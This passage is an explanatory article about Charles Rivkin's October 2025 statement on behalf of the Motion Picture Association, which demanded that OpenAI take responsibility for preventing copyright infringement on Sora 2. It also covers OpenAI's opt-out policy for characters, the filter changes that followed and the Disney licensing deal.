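# Charles Rivkin's October 2025 statement on OpenAI's Sora 2 and copyright

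## How Sora 2 handled studios' characters at launch

On 6 October 2025 Charles Rivkin, chairman and chief executive of the Motion Picture Association (MPA), issued a short statement about Sora 2, which generated a few seconds of video with sound from a typed description. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released Sora 2 six days earlier, and it closed the app in April 2026. Rivkin said that videos infringing MPA members' films, shows and characters had spread on OpenAI's service and across social media, and that OpenAI, not the copyright owners, had to prevent this.

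The complaint arose from a default setting. In the first days after launch, Sora 2 would usually generate SpongeBob SquarePants for a user who asked for him, unless the company that owns the character had already told OpenAI not to allow it.

The Motion Picture Association (MPA) is the trade body of the major US film studios and streaming services. It advocates for them publicly around the world, which includes protecting their films and series from unlicensed use. The association's *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) lists seven members: the studios of Disney, Universal, Paramount, Sony and Warner Bros. Discovery, along with Netflix and Amazon, whose Prime Video and MGM businesses count as one member. Nintendo is not a member, though its characters featured in many of the best-known Sora clips.

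### Copyright and the two default rules

Copyright gives the owner of a creative work, called the rightsholder, control over copying it, distributing it, and showing or performing it in public. It also covers derivative works, which are new works based on the original, such as a sequel or a film of a novel. Anyone else needs permission unless an exception applies. The main exception in the United States is fair use, which permits some unlicensed uses. Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing factors that include its purpose, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original.

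Copyright can protect a character as well as the film or episode it appears in, if the character is distinctive enough, so a clip can infringe without copying any of a studio's footage. In CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley predicted that a lot of the videos people made of cartoon characters would infringe. A parody has a better claim to fair use than a straight imitation, as Barkin says of Sora's output in *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate*.

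Barkin also separates the question of whether OpenAI may train a model on copyrighted films without permission from the question of whether the resulting clips are lawful. The rule that angered the studios concerned the clips. A rightsholder who objected could have a character kept out of Sora's videos. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, pointed out that this is different from removing the films from the training data, and much easier to do.

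An opt-in rule allows a character to appear only after its owner agrees, while an opt-out rule allows it to appear until the owner objects. The two rules can have the same result if the owner responds promptly, but an owner who does nothing keeps the character out only under the opt-in rule. OpenAI had at least contacted large studios before the launch. Barkin worried that smaller creators might not learn that they had anything to object to.

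### The app

OpenAI had previewed an earlier Sora in February 2024 and opened it to the public that December. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), dated 30 September, announced a new model and a social app for the iPhone. Access was free but by invitation, and at first only in the United States and Canada. The new model produced dialogue and sound effects synchronized with the video. Clips were ten seconds long, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025).

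Users could publish their clips to a feed, where others could watch them and "remix" them into their own variants. By default, the feed favoured videos from people the user followed and videos that OpenAI's system rated as likely to inspire the user to make something. Such a feed would probably quickly produce many variants of a popular joke about a popular character, though OpenAI published no figures on this.

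The app's main attraction was cameo, a feature that let users put themselves or their friends into a scene. OpenAI built consent checks into it. To create a cameo, a user recorded a short video. Seetharaman and Chmielewski, reporting the launch for Reuters, described a "liveness check" in which the user turned their head in different directions and read out a random string of numbers. The user then decided who could use the cameo, could withdraw it later, and could see every video containing it, including other people's unpublished drafts. OpenAI promised to block all depictions of public figures who had not made a cameo themselves.

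At launch, Sora 2 had an opt-in rule for real faces and an opt-out rule for fictional characters. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the difference to the Wall Street Journal, in a remark quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI's Sora promises 'unprecedented realism' in AI-generated videos*: "Our general approach has been to treat likeness and copyright distinctly."

Technical limits do not easily explain this. *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), which OpenAI published the same day as the app, described guardrails that examined the user's prompt, multiple frames of the finished video and a transcript of the speech. They looked for sexual material, terrorist propaganda and content promoting self-harm. They also blocked attempts to generate music that imitated living artists or existing works, so OpenAI was already screening for one kind of copyrighted material without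 waiting for the owners to complain. Its list of protections does not mention fictional characters. A character filter would have missed some, as every such filter does, but OpenAI could easily have checked for the word "Pikachu".

OpenAI officials told Seetharaman and Chmielewski that the policy continued the company's existing approach to images. That approach had already caused a controversy in March 2025, when users of ChatGPT's image generator made many pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. OpenAI's engineers then added a guardrail against imitating the style of a living artist. According to Jackson, this guardrail carried over to Sora 2.

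### How the opt-out rule worked

The original opt-out rule lasted three days after launch, until Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a change on 3 October. Studios had learned of the rule only shortly before launch. Babu (2025), in *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 29 September that OpenAI had begun notifying talent agencies and studios over the previous week. OpenAI officials spoke of talks with rightsholders over "recent weeks", which would still have given studios only a few weeks to go through catalogues built up over decades. Newcomer's *Hollywood Sees OpenAI Turning its Back on the Movies* reports that the company held hardly any meetings and tersely informed the studios the week before release, partly for fear of leaks.

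*Hollywood-AI battle heats up, as OpenAI and studios clash over copyrights*, by Lee and Masunaga, cites two people familiar with the talks who said OpenAI wanted studios to specify which intellectual property they were withdrawing. A general letter covering everything a studio owned would not be enough. OpenAI confirmed to The Guardian, in *OpenAI Promises More 'Granular Control' to Copyright Owners*, that individual artists and studios could not have a blanket opt-out, but could flag infringement through a "copyright disputes form".

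That left a rightsholder with two options. It could ask OpenAI to block a named character, so that Sora would refuse later requests for it, or to take down a particular video. Varun Shetty, OpenAI's head of media partnerships, offered both in a statement to NPR's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025), and said that users were eager to connect with characters and worlds they love. On a literal reading, a request to block SpongeBob would have left Patrick and Squidward available until somebody named them too. TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood's Uneasy Alliance With AI* called the process onerous and doubted that any company had the staff for it.

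The form suits the second request better than the first. In the version online in June 2026, OpenAI's *Copyright disputes* is only for reporting alleged infringements. The person filing it declares a good-faith belief that the material is unauthorised and, under penalty of perjury, that they are entitled to act for the owner. OpenAI may then pass the owner's name and the details of the report to whoever posted the video. The process works only after a video exists and the owner has found it, so it is an odd way for a company to try to keep a character out from the start.

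Disney opted out before the launch, according to people who spoke to Seetharaman and Chmielewski. It is unclear how a whole studio did so when OpenAI was refusing blanket requests; perhaps Disney supplied a list. The request had some effect. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* relays users' reports that Sora refused to produce Spider-Man and Darth Vader.

Accounts differ on whether actors also had to opt out. Lee and Masunaga's two sources said that actors would be included unless they objected. OpenAI denies this and says it always meant to give actors and other public figures control over their likeness. The A.V. Club's *Hollywood agents say Sam Altman double-crossed them*, drawing on interviews in the Hollywood Reporter, reports agents' claims that OpenAI told some agencies their clients would have to opt in and others that they would have to opt out. If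 so, both accounts could be partly right. The product as released fits OpenAI's account. The Journal reported on 29 September that public figures would appear only with permission, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts Sora 2 AI video generator app with sound and self-insertion* records that OpenAI's presenters described cameos as fully opt-in on launch day. What OpenAI's executives privately told agents before the launch remains disputed.

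### What users made

Copyrighted characters filled Sora 2's feed as soon as it launched. 404 Media's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus* opens with its reporter watching Pikachu steal Poké Balls from a CVS pharmacy, then SpongeBob as Hitler giving a speech about the "scourge of fish", and describes many similar videos. In an early craze, users generated police bodycam footage of SpongeBob swearing at an officer during a traffic stop and then speeding off.

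Getting such results took no skill. The entertainment journalist Matt Belloni asked for Cartman, from *South Park*, doing the "you can't handle the truth" speech from the film *A Few Good Men*. He posted the clip on 2 October, and Mediaweek's *From Pikachu going to war to Wednesday Addams lunching* judged that it completely captured the show's animation and voice work. According to Music Business Worldwide, The Hollywood Reporter's own prompts produced material from *South Park*, *Rick and Morty*, *Dune* and the video game *Red Dead Redemption*. The app refused some requests, but the legal blog TechnoLlama's *Sora 2 and the end of copyright as we know it* found "practically no copyright filters whatsoever".

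The owner of each of these characters matters to Rivkin's complaint because he was speaking for seven companies and their affiliates. SpongeBob, for example, comes from Nickelodeon, which belongs to the same group as Paramount Pictures. Press coverage tended to group the characters together regardless of owner. Gizmodo's *The First 24 Hours of Sora 2* adds several video game characters to 404 Media's list.

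| Owner | In the MPA? | Early clips |
|---|---|---|
| Paramount | Yes | SpongeBob as Hitler; Cartman whispering in an ASMR video (404 Media); SpongeBob at the traffic stop (TheWrap) |
| Warner Bros. Discovery | Yes | Rick and Morty inside the games *Minecraft* and *Breath of the Wild* (404 Media) |
| Disney | Yes | A fake *Star Wars*; a scene from *The Simpsons* that does not exist (404 Media) |
| Universal | Yes | A fake *Jurassic Park* (404 Media) |
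| Nintendo, with its partners in Pokémon | No | Pikachu shoplifting; Mario on a game's title screen; Toad lifting weights (404 Media) |
| Sega and Konami | No | Sonic the Hedgehog; Solid Snake (Gizmodo) |
| Lionsgate | No | A fake *La La Land* (404 Media) |

The Disney row is awkward for OpenAI because Disney had already opted out. OpenAI blocked the name Darth Vader, but *Star Wars* material evidently still appeared in the feed.

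Nintendo may well have been the worst-affected company. The fan site Nintendo Wire thought Nintendo's franchises were more common in the app than any other company's, with thousands of videos of Mario, Link and Pikachu. Axios' *Sora shows tech is still moving fast and breaking things* lists among the early viral examples a clip in which a synthetic Altman watches a line of Pokémon march past and says he hopes Nintendo doesn't sue. Nintendo is not an MPA member, but the MPA's members also had plenty to complain about. They own three of the four franchises that The Guardian named from its look at the feed: SpongeBob, *South Park*, and *Rick and Morty*. The fourth was Pokémon.

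The clips in these reports establish that Sora 2 would produce studios' characters on request and that many people made such requests. The reports don't give the share of all Sora videos that contained one. Nobody in them counted systematically, the feed differed from user to user, and reporters went looking for violations, as 404 Media admits journalists do with any new tool.

People needed an invitation to make clips, but anyone could see the ones that were shared outside the app. Gizmodo found clips on other social platforms within the first day, and Futurism's *Lives in a Meth Lab Under the Sea* found several SpongeBob videos by searching X. Some users combined *South Park* clips into episodes and posted them elsewhere, according to Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?*. Removing a video from Sora would not remove these copies, although every video exported from the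 app had a visible watermark and OpenAI said it could trace videos back to Sora with high accuracy.

Demand for the Sora app was high, though most people could not yet use it. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated 56,000 installs on 30 September and 108,000 the next day. 9to5Mac reported that Sora was among the top three apps in Apple's US App Store, and in first place a day later. By Appfigures' estimate, Sora had fewer first-day installs than ChatGPT (81,000) or Gemini (80,000). Digital Watch's *Appfigures revises iOS estimates as Sora's launch on Android launch leaps ahead* reports that the firm later raised Sora's first-day figure to about 110,000, so the comparison with ChatGPT and Gemini may not hold. Not every install represented a user, since anyone could download the app but needed an invitation to use it.

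## What Rivkin demanded, and the case for it

Rivkin's statement is four sentences long. He issued it on Monday 6 October, three days after Altman promised rightsholders more control over their characters, so he was responding to that promise as well as the launch. The A.V. Club called it a "rare statement" from the association. Most of the studios he spoke for said little in public. When TheWrap asked about Sora 2, Warner Bros. Discovery would not discuss possible legal action and the other major studios did not reply.

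### The four sentences

Rivkin began by asserting that videos infringing his members' work "have proliferated" on Sora and across social media. He stated the infringement as fact and gave no examples, though the press had already reported many. Some of the clips might have been fair use as parodies, but many simply put a familiar character into a new joke, and Rivkin's claim required only that many videos infringed.

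Rivkin's main claim was that, although OpenAI had said it would "soon" offer more control (the quotation marks are his), the company "must acknowledge it remains their responsibility – not rightsholders' – to prevent infringement" on Sora 2. The word "remains" implies that OpenAI had this duty before the launch and that Altman's promise did not change it. On this view, OpenAI is still responsible if Paramount never touches the new settings, or if it forbids SpongeBob and the filter misses him. Rivkin gave no reasons for this beyond the appeal to copyright law at the end of his statement.

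Rivkin complained about clips on social media generally, but asked OpenAI to prevent infringement only on its own service. This narrower duty is sensible enough, because OpenAI could not police X or TikTok, and stopping Sora from generating a clip also keeps it off those platforms.

Rivkin then called for "immediate and decisive action", plainly in reply to "soon", but he did not specify the action. The phrase could mean blocking more prompts, deleting the existing clips, or taking the app offline.

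He finished by saying that "well-established copyright law" protects creators and "applies here", but he cited no statute or case. Hardly anyone would deny that copyright law applies to Sora in some way, but people dispute what it requires of a company whose users type the prompts. Rivkin asserted his position on that without arguing for it. He also switched from "rightsholders" to "creators", who are usually different people in film, since the studio normally owns the copyright and the writers, animators and actors who made the film do not.

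### What Rivkin left out

Rivkin gave no count of infringing videos, set no deadline and named no remedy. He did not ask for an opt-in rule, though the actors' union did later that week. Asking for a result rather than a specific rule made his demand harder to satisfy in one respect, since a company could adopt an opt-in rule and still fall short if its filters let infringing videos through. A person familiar with Warner Bros. Discovery told TheWrap that the company had already reported *Rick and Morty* characters getting past Sora's guardrails.

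He did not threaten to sue either. The MPA itself would have had trouble suing, because the studios own the films and US law generally lets only the owner or exclusive licensee of a right sue for its infringement. But OpenAI already had reason to expect that the studios might sue. Disney and Universal had sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters, and Warner Bros. Discovery later did the same. In September, Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter to Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. Steven Stein, an entertainment litigator at the firm Greenberg Glusker, told TheWrap that the Sora 2 videos did the same thing the studios had sued Midjourney for.

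Rivkin objected to the videos Sora produced but made no claim about the films that may have been used to train it. The Motion Picture Association (2023) was similarly cautious in a written statement to a Senate forum in November 2023, where it rejected both the view that training on copyrighted work is always fair use and the view that it never is, and said courts should decide case by case. Its members also use AI in their own visual effects, such as de-aging actors and removing unwanted objects from a shot, so they have some reason not to want a sweeping rule. By objecting only to the output, Rivkin avoided the argument over training. His complaint was also easier to support, because viewers can recognise SpongeBob in a clip, while proving what OpenAI copied during training, and that it had no right to, takes years of litigation.

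### Why owners should not have to object

The best case for Rivkin starts from the fact that copyright protects owners even if they do not watch for infringement. Suppose a publisher writes to a novelist that it will reprint her book unless she objects by Friday. If she never opens the letter, the reprint still infringes her copyright.

Disney made this argument directly to OpenAI in a letter that CNBC's *Top Hollywood agencies slam OpenAI's Sora as 'exploitation'* (2025) dates to the week of the launch. Disney wrote that copying, distributing, displaying or performing its works and characters without authorisation was infringement, and that it was "not required to 'opt out'" "to preserve or pursue its rights under copyright law". It also told OpenAI to keep all Disney property out of Sora, the kind of blanket request OpenAI had been refusing. That request may be the opt-out that Reuters'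 sources described.

Warner Bros. Discovery took the same position, saying in a statement to Lee and Masunaga that "decades of enforceable copyright law" establish that owners need not opt out to prevent infringing uses. Ray Seilie, an entertainment litigator they interviewed, said that an owner does not have to "go around and tell other people to stop using it", and that anyone who uses the owner's material does so at their own risk. He also said that a copyright holder has full control over the material, which is too strong, given fair use. But his narrower point, that an owner's silence is not permission, seems right.

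This shows only that Paramount can still complain after Sora has generated a SpongeBob clip, not that OpenAI had to block the clip beforehand instead of deleting it when Paramount asked. Rivkin needs another argument for that duty, and there is a good one based on who is in a position to prevent the infringement.

OpenAI receives every prompt before the video exists, while the copyright owner sees the video only after somebody has posted it, if at all. Rightsholders could not feasibly find every use of their material, said Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, national executive director of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*. Those who did find something faced a slow process. An agency executive told The Hollywood Reporter that OpenAI launched Sora 2 without any staff dedicated to copyright guardrails and had since assigned a few, according to The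 A.V. Club's summary of the article.

The work also grows with the number of services. Google already had a rival video generator, Veo 3, and Elon Musk's company xAI unveiled a new version of its own the day after Rivkin's statement. If they all adopted an opt-out rule, Paramount would have to register SpongeBob with each of them, and do the same for every new character. Paramount could probably manage this, but a two-person animation studio could not. Rob Rosenberg, a lawyer and former Showtime executive, called the arrangement a "false bargain" in which OpenAI may use the work unless the owner objects. "And if you didn't, it's your fault," he said.

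It is reasonable for owners to do some of the work, because OpenAI can't know who owns every obscure webcomic character or which uses an owner has already licensed, and owners can. Even a company acting in good faith would want owners to send it lists. This is a reason for owners to help with the hard cases, but it does little to justify generating SpongeBob until Paramount complains, since OpenAI knew that somebody owned SpongeBob.

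The Motion Picture Association (MPA) had already argued that an AI company's control over its product makes it responsible for what users do with it. The technology trade group TechNet had told the US Copyright Office that blaming the developer for infringing output made no more sense than blaming the maker of a word processor for a plagiarised novel. In December 2023, the MPA (2023) replied that an AI developer runs a service and has made "specific choices regarding what outputs it is designed to create", including its guardrails, whereas the maker of a video recorder has no further dealings with the buyer after the sale. Sora 2 fits this description of a developer's role unusually well, because OpenAI also hosted the finished clips and chose which ones to show people.

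In that filing, though, the association claimed only that developers "may be secondarily liable" for what users generate, meaning liable for someone else's infringement. Rivkin's word "responsibility" covers both that theory and the stronger one that OpenAI itself was doing the copying, and he did not say which he meant.

The timing of Altman's promise strengthens Rivkin's case. The new controls would apply only to future videos. By 6 October people had been making clips and reposting them elsewhere for six days, and if Paramount later switched on a setting, that would not remove those clips or make them lawful. OpenAI had also gained from the launch, with CNBC reporting that Sora quickly reached a million downloads. If later controls excused the earlier copying, any company could launch with everybody's characters, build an audience, and then start asking permission. Stein said AI companies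 habitually do roughly this because they find it "better to beg for forgiveness than ask for permission".

### Actors and agents

By the end of the week the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, and the big talent agencies had joined in, which Lee and Masunaga called a rare moment of consensus in Hollywood. In a memo to members on 9 October, Crabtree-Ireland and the union's president, Sean Astin, went further than Rivkin, writing that "Opt-out isn't consent — let alone informed consent", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's Sean Astin Condemns Sora 2's 'Opt-Out' Copyright Model*. They asked what copyright would mean if AI companies could shift the burden to rightsholders, and said that opt-out threatened the industry's economic foundation. They credited OpenAI for the cameo feature, which was opt-in.

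The agencies talked more about pay. Creative Artists Agency (CAA), which represents Tom Hanks and Scarlett Johansson, described "control, permission for use and compensation" as a fundamental right, in a statement in TheWrap's *CAA Takes Hard Line Against OpenAI's Sora*. The agency also said it was open to hearing OpenAI's solutions. United Talent Agency called the use of its clients' property without consent, credit or compensation "exploitation, not innovation".

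WME, whose clients include Oprah Winfrey, notified OpenAI that all its clients were opting out, whether or not the owners of the films and shows they appeared in had done so. This was prudent, but it meant using the procedure that Disney said nobody needed. According to The A.V. Club, some people in the industry worried that by dealing with OpenAI at all, they might permanently accept that it was their job to notify the company.

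These groups support Rivkin's claim less directly than their agreement with him suggests. The agencies and the union agreed that people should ask before using somebody else's property, but they and Rivkin were not all talking about the same property. An actor's main interest is in their face and voice, whose use is governed by laws other than copyright.

### Rivkin's earlier position

Rivkin's appeal to existing law matched his association's position for the previous two years, though he had not made much of it himself before. In September 2023 he spoke at the first of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, private meetings where senators heard from industry, unions and researchers. *Charles Rivkin Remarks for U.S. Senate AI Insight Forums Kick-Off* (Rivkin, 2023) does not mention copyright. He called AI "another powerful tool in the hands of human creators" and said his industry would welcome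 a discussion of legislation, provided it did not stifle innovation or compromise the First Amendment. The copyright argument came that November from Ben Sheffner, an MPA lawyer. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists him among those attending the seventh forum. In its written statement for that session, the association granted that AI raised novel questions but argued that Congress should not pass new copyright legislation because "well-established" copyright doctrines, the adjective Rivkin later used about Sora 2, could answer them. The studios had a practical reason to prefer existing law, because some technology companies and libraries wanted the United States to add exceptions for AI training, as some other countries have.

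### Whether the studios were really after licences

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt the motive. Legal experts told Lee and Masunaga that the outcry might be a strategy to force OpenAI into licensing deals. People in the industry were already thinking about terms, and several said a flat fee would not work. On 11 December 2025, about ten weeks after its letter, Disney agreed to let more than 200 of its characters appear in Sora and announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *OpenAI and Disney just ended the 'war' between AI and Hollywood*.

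Earlier events fit this theory less well. OpenAI executives visited Los Angeles in February 2025 to seek studio partnerships on Sora, and the studios turned them down. Steinberg (2025), in *OpenAI can't afford to ignore Hollywood's warning*, cites a Bloomberg report that the studios worried about how OpenAI would use their data and about a union backlash. Perhaps they were also holding out for a better offer. But a studio that only wanted a deal could have started negotiating then, and Rivkin's statement does not mention payment.

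Rivkin could be right about who has to prevent infringement even if every studio did want a licence. A licence is worth paying for only if the owner can refuse to grant one. Under the opt-out rule, OpenAI was already using SpongeBob, and without a deal Paramount could only keep filing objections. An opt-in rule would have required OpenAI to get Paramount's agreement first. Studios that wanted to license their characters therefore had as much reason to back Rivkin as studios that wanted to keep them out of Sora for good.

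The performers were in a different position, since a studio can license a character without settling what the actors are owed. SAG-AFTRA still insisted on "the informed consent of the performers" in its response to the Disney deal, which Gizmodo quoted in *Hollywood's Labor Unions Respond to Disney's Dystopian New AI Deal*.

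## How OpenAI answered, in words and in its product

Altman announced OpenAI's main concession on his blog late on Friday 3 October, as Cartoon Brew reported, and Rivkin complained the following Monday. Some journalists later reversed the order. Gizmodo's *You Can’t Use Copyrighted Characters in OpenAI’s Sora Anymore* implies that the MPA complained first and that OpenAI then quickly gave in.

Rivkin's public statement can't have caused a change that OpenAI had already announced. Scientific American attributes the first restrictions to a wave of copyright complaints in the two days after launch. MPA members probably made some of them, since Disney sent its letter that week.

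### No public answer to the MPA

OpenAI did not respond to CNBC's request for comment on Rivkin's statement, according to the copy of CNBC's story in Newsio's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 must stop allowing copyright infringement, Motion Picture Association says* (2025). A spokesman also did not respond when TheWrap asked about the changes to Sora and OpenAI's relationship with the studios. On the day Rivkin issued his statement, Altman took reporters' questions in San Francisco at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference. Two journalists published accounts of that session, and neither reports him mentioning the MPA.

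OpenAI came closest to replying in a statement from Shetty, its head of media partnerships, which Lee and Masunaga printed that week in a story that also quoted Rivkin. Shetty said OpenAI was "engaging directly with studios and rightsholders", and that users' interest in their favourite characters was an opportunity for owners to connect with fans. He did not say who had to prevent infringement. The statement seems to have been a stock answer, since OpenAI used the same opening sentence, with a clause about Japan added, when a Japanese trade association representing Studio Ghibli and others complained a few weeks later (Fortune, 2025).

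OpenAI was more accommodating to performers. On 20 October MPR News (2025) reported that SAG-AFTRA, the talent agencies and OpenAI all supported the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill similar to a California law that requires performers' consent before digitally replicating them. Supporting the bill required fairly little change from OpenAI, which already had an opt-in rule for faces, and did not address the use of the studios' characters.

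### What Altman promised

Altman announced in *Sora update #1* that OpenAI would "soon" give rightsholders finer control over their characters and try sharing revenue with those who wanted their characters in Sora.

Altman described the new controls as "similar to the opt-in model for likeness but with additional controls". Many reporters, including those at CNBC and Gizmodo, shortened this to a switch to opt-in. Cartoon Brew more carefully wrote that the policy would move closer to the rule for likenesses. Under that rule, nobody's face could appear as a cameo until that person had recorded a video. Altman did not say whether a character would also stay out of Sora if its owner said nothing. He said owners could specify how people used their characters, "including not at all", but an opt-out system with better settings would also allow that.

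OpenAI later came closer to promising an opt-in rule. In its November reply to the Japanese association, the company said it had set guardrails to prevent people from generating well-known characters without the copyright owners' consent, Fortune reported. That is an opt-in rule only for famous characters, although Altman had written that OpenAI wanted "to apply the same standard towards everyone". A two-person animation studio or the creator of an obscure webcomic would still have to find infringing clips and report them.

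It is also unclear how much of the promised control OpenAI ever built for copyright owners. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026) describes in some detail how users could restrict videos of themselves. For copyright owners, it offers only to honour takedown requests, as OpenAI had offered on launch day. OpenAI may have arranged other settings with studios privately. Users, however, got their new controls quickly. On 5 October 2025, Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, announced that people could attach written instructions to their cameos, such as not to put them in political videos.

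### OpenAI's argument

Altman mainly argued that rightsholders would benefit. He called the videos "interactive fan fiction" and said that many rightsholders were very excited and expected the videos to bring them a lot of value. He repeated this to reporters on 6 October. According to Sources' *Hollywood has no idea what to do about AI*, he said that rightsholders believed the videos would "deepen connection" with their audiences.

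This argument has some merit. Studios often tolerate fan fiction because keen fans are good customers, and a child who spends an afternoon making Pikachu videos may well want a Pikachu toy. But most fan fiction writers are amateurs who earn nothing from it, while OpenAI was a large company looking for a way to charge for the videos. Copyright owners also choose whether to tolerate fan fiction, and the opt-out rule took that choice away from owners who had not heard of the rule.

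Altman's evidence came from his own conversations with rights owners, none of whom he named. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, recorded the same week, he said that far more owners had contacted him to make sure they got enough videos than to say they wanted none. He granted that this was "a biased sample", which it surely was, because a studio that wants to keep its characters out is more likely to have a lawyer write. He added that most owners wanted to set rules, such as barring a character from saying anything offensive. He predicted that within about a year owners would be complaining that OpenAI was unfairly leaving their characters out, but Sora closed too soon to test this.

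Revenue sharing was the least developed part of the offer. Altman gave no percentage and wrote that the exact model would take trial and error. OpenAI also had little revenue to share because access to the app was free. Altman wrote that people were making many more videos than he had expected, often for very small audiences. He told Stratechery that no advertising model could cover the cost of people making jokes for three friends, so some users would have to pay for each video.

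Shetty had made a different argument a few days earlier in an interview with Newcomer. He defended the opt-out rule as giving users creative freedom, and said that everyone else was doing the same and OpenAI had to keep up. Bryn Mooser, co-founder of the AI film studio Asteria, called this "an insane take" and one that "you don't say out loud". Newcomer published Shetty's remarks on 3 October, and Altman announced the change a few hours later.

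Shetty's point would explain why a company might not want to go first, but it doesn't make the videos lawful. If every company reasoned this way, each could cite the others and none would ask permission. Shetty's point is also hard to reconcile with Altman's remark to reporters on 6 October, "Not for much longer will we have the only good video model". If OpenAI was that far ahead, it could probably have been stricter than its rivals for a few months without much harm to its business.

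Altman also argued that OpenAI could learn how society would react only by releasing the product. *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama* (Field, 2025) quotes him saying that video "felt more different to images than people expected". He argued that people ignore what OpenAI says about its technology until they can use it, so technology and society have to develop together. He denied that this was moving fast and breaking things, and said users were complaining that Sora was "way too restrictive".

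OpenAI plausibly misjudged how strongly people would react to video, but it had already had a warning in March, when people objected to its Studio Ghibli-style pictures. Those pictures imitated a style, which copyright does not protect, while Sora was generating actual characters, so OpenAI might have expected a stronger reaction. OpenAI also did not need an opt-out rule to learn from releasing Sora. It could have launched with the studios' characters blocked, watched what users did with everything else, and added characters as owners agreed.

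Some critics suspected OpenAI had wanted the controversy. Ed Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, wrote that the launch came with "highly orchestrated gaslighting to maximize the media coverage". OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, denied this in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025). "It was absolutely not a press stunt," he said, adding that he would have run a stunt differently. He said OpenAI had followed a "thoughtful, deliberative process" and had consulted rightsholders before and after the release.

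Chang is probably right that it was not a stunt. OpenAI was already defending numerous copyright suits, and its lawyers would probably not have wanted the app's feed to provide evidence for another. The attention helped the app, but that does not show that anyone planned it. Chang's account of the consultation is harder to accept, because OpenAI had given the studios only about a week's notice of a policy it had already decided on.

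### What changed in the app

OpenAI began blocking more characters on the Friday of Altman's post, according to TheWrap, so it had tightened the app before Rivkin demanded "immediate and decisive action". By the end of the following week, OpenAI was telling Lee and Masunaga that guardrails blocked requests for well-known characters, reviewers took down already posted videos that broke the updated policy, and copyright owners could still ask it to remove particular videos.

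The speed of the blocking is awkward for OpenAI because if it could block many famous characters within three days of launch, it could presumably have done so at launch.

The new filters still let protected material through. TheWrap's reporter tried the app after they were in place and soon had a video with Godzilla dancing in the background and another with TIE fighters from *Star Wars*, although Disney had already told OpenAI to exclude all its property. The reporter also found videos still up that used *South Park*-style animation or looked like the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Altman had warned in his post that "edge cases" would get through and that the filters would take some iteration. But a TIE fighter is hardly an edge case, since most people who have seen a *Star Wars* film would recognise one.

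The app also refused lawful requests. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*, published eight days after launch, reports that the app refused requests for Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh, characters in the public domain, which anyone can use without permission. When the reporter asked for Dracula hanging out in Paris, the app refused because of possible "similarity to third-party content".

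Some of these refusals are easier to defend than others. Steamboat Willie is the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse, and Disney still holds the copyright in later versions, so a request for the 1928 character could easily produce a protected one. The same risk applies to Pooh, whom Disney redrew. Dracula comes from a novel published in 1897, and a filter that blocks a request to show him visiting Paris is probably too broad.

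The blocks angered users. One wrote on Reddit that playing with copyrighted material was "the only reason this app was so fun", according to Gizmodo, and another blamed "leftist ideology". TheWrap describes a clip in which Martin Luther King Jr. calls for an end to the blocks.

A stricter filter usually catches more infringing videos but also refuses more lawful ones, while a better filter can reduce both errors. The two kinds of failure therefore don't show that OpenAI had found a reasonable middle. OpenAI published no error rates, so outsiders could not tell how often either failure happened or whether the filters were improving. The examples come from a few reporters' tests in the first days after the change.

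On 6 October, the day of Rivkin's statement, OpenAI also made Sora 2 available outside its own app by releasing a preview in its API, which lets developers build the model into their own products. Field reports that when a journalist asked how the safeguards would work in the API, Altman did not give a specific answer.

### The Disney agreement

Altman's claim that owners would want to take part became much more plausible on 11 December 2025, when Disney announced that it would become the first major company to license its characters to Sora. The agreement was to run for three years and covered more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*, along with their costumes, props, vehicles and settings. Users could also have put them into still pictures with ChatGPT's image generator. Disney planned to stream selected Sora videos on Disney+, build new products with OpenAI's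 models and give its staff ChatGPT.

The characters were animated, masked or non-human. They included Darth Vader, and Luke Skywalker only in an animated or illustrated version. Disney excluded actors' faces and voices, which avoided the most difficult part of the dispute with performers.

Disney was also to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, rights to buy more shares later at an agreed price. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) describes the deal as entirely in warrants, with no cash licence fee. Disney, the one large owner that agreed to take part, was therefore not relying on the revenue sharing Altman had offered in October.

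OpenAI gave Disney something like the assurance Rivkin had asked for. Disney said that both companies had affirmed a commitment to "robust controls" whose purposes included respecting content owners' rights in the models' output. But a shared commitment is vaguer than an admission that preventing infringement is OpenAI's job, and OpenAI made it with a company that was about to become its shareholder.

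The Disney deal supports Altman on one point and Rivkin on another. Disney wanted its characters in Sora subject to restrictions, as Altman had said big rights holders would. But OpenAI negotiated for permission first, which fits Rivkin's argument that OpenAI could not leave it to owners to keep their characters out.

Disney said in the announcement that the two companies still had to negotiate definitive agreements and get board approval, and that it expected the first videos in early 2026. Disney said in February 2026, in remarks on its quarterly results, that it still planned to put Sora videos on Disney+.

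### The closure of Sora

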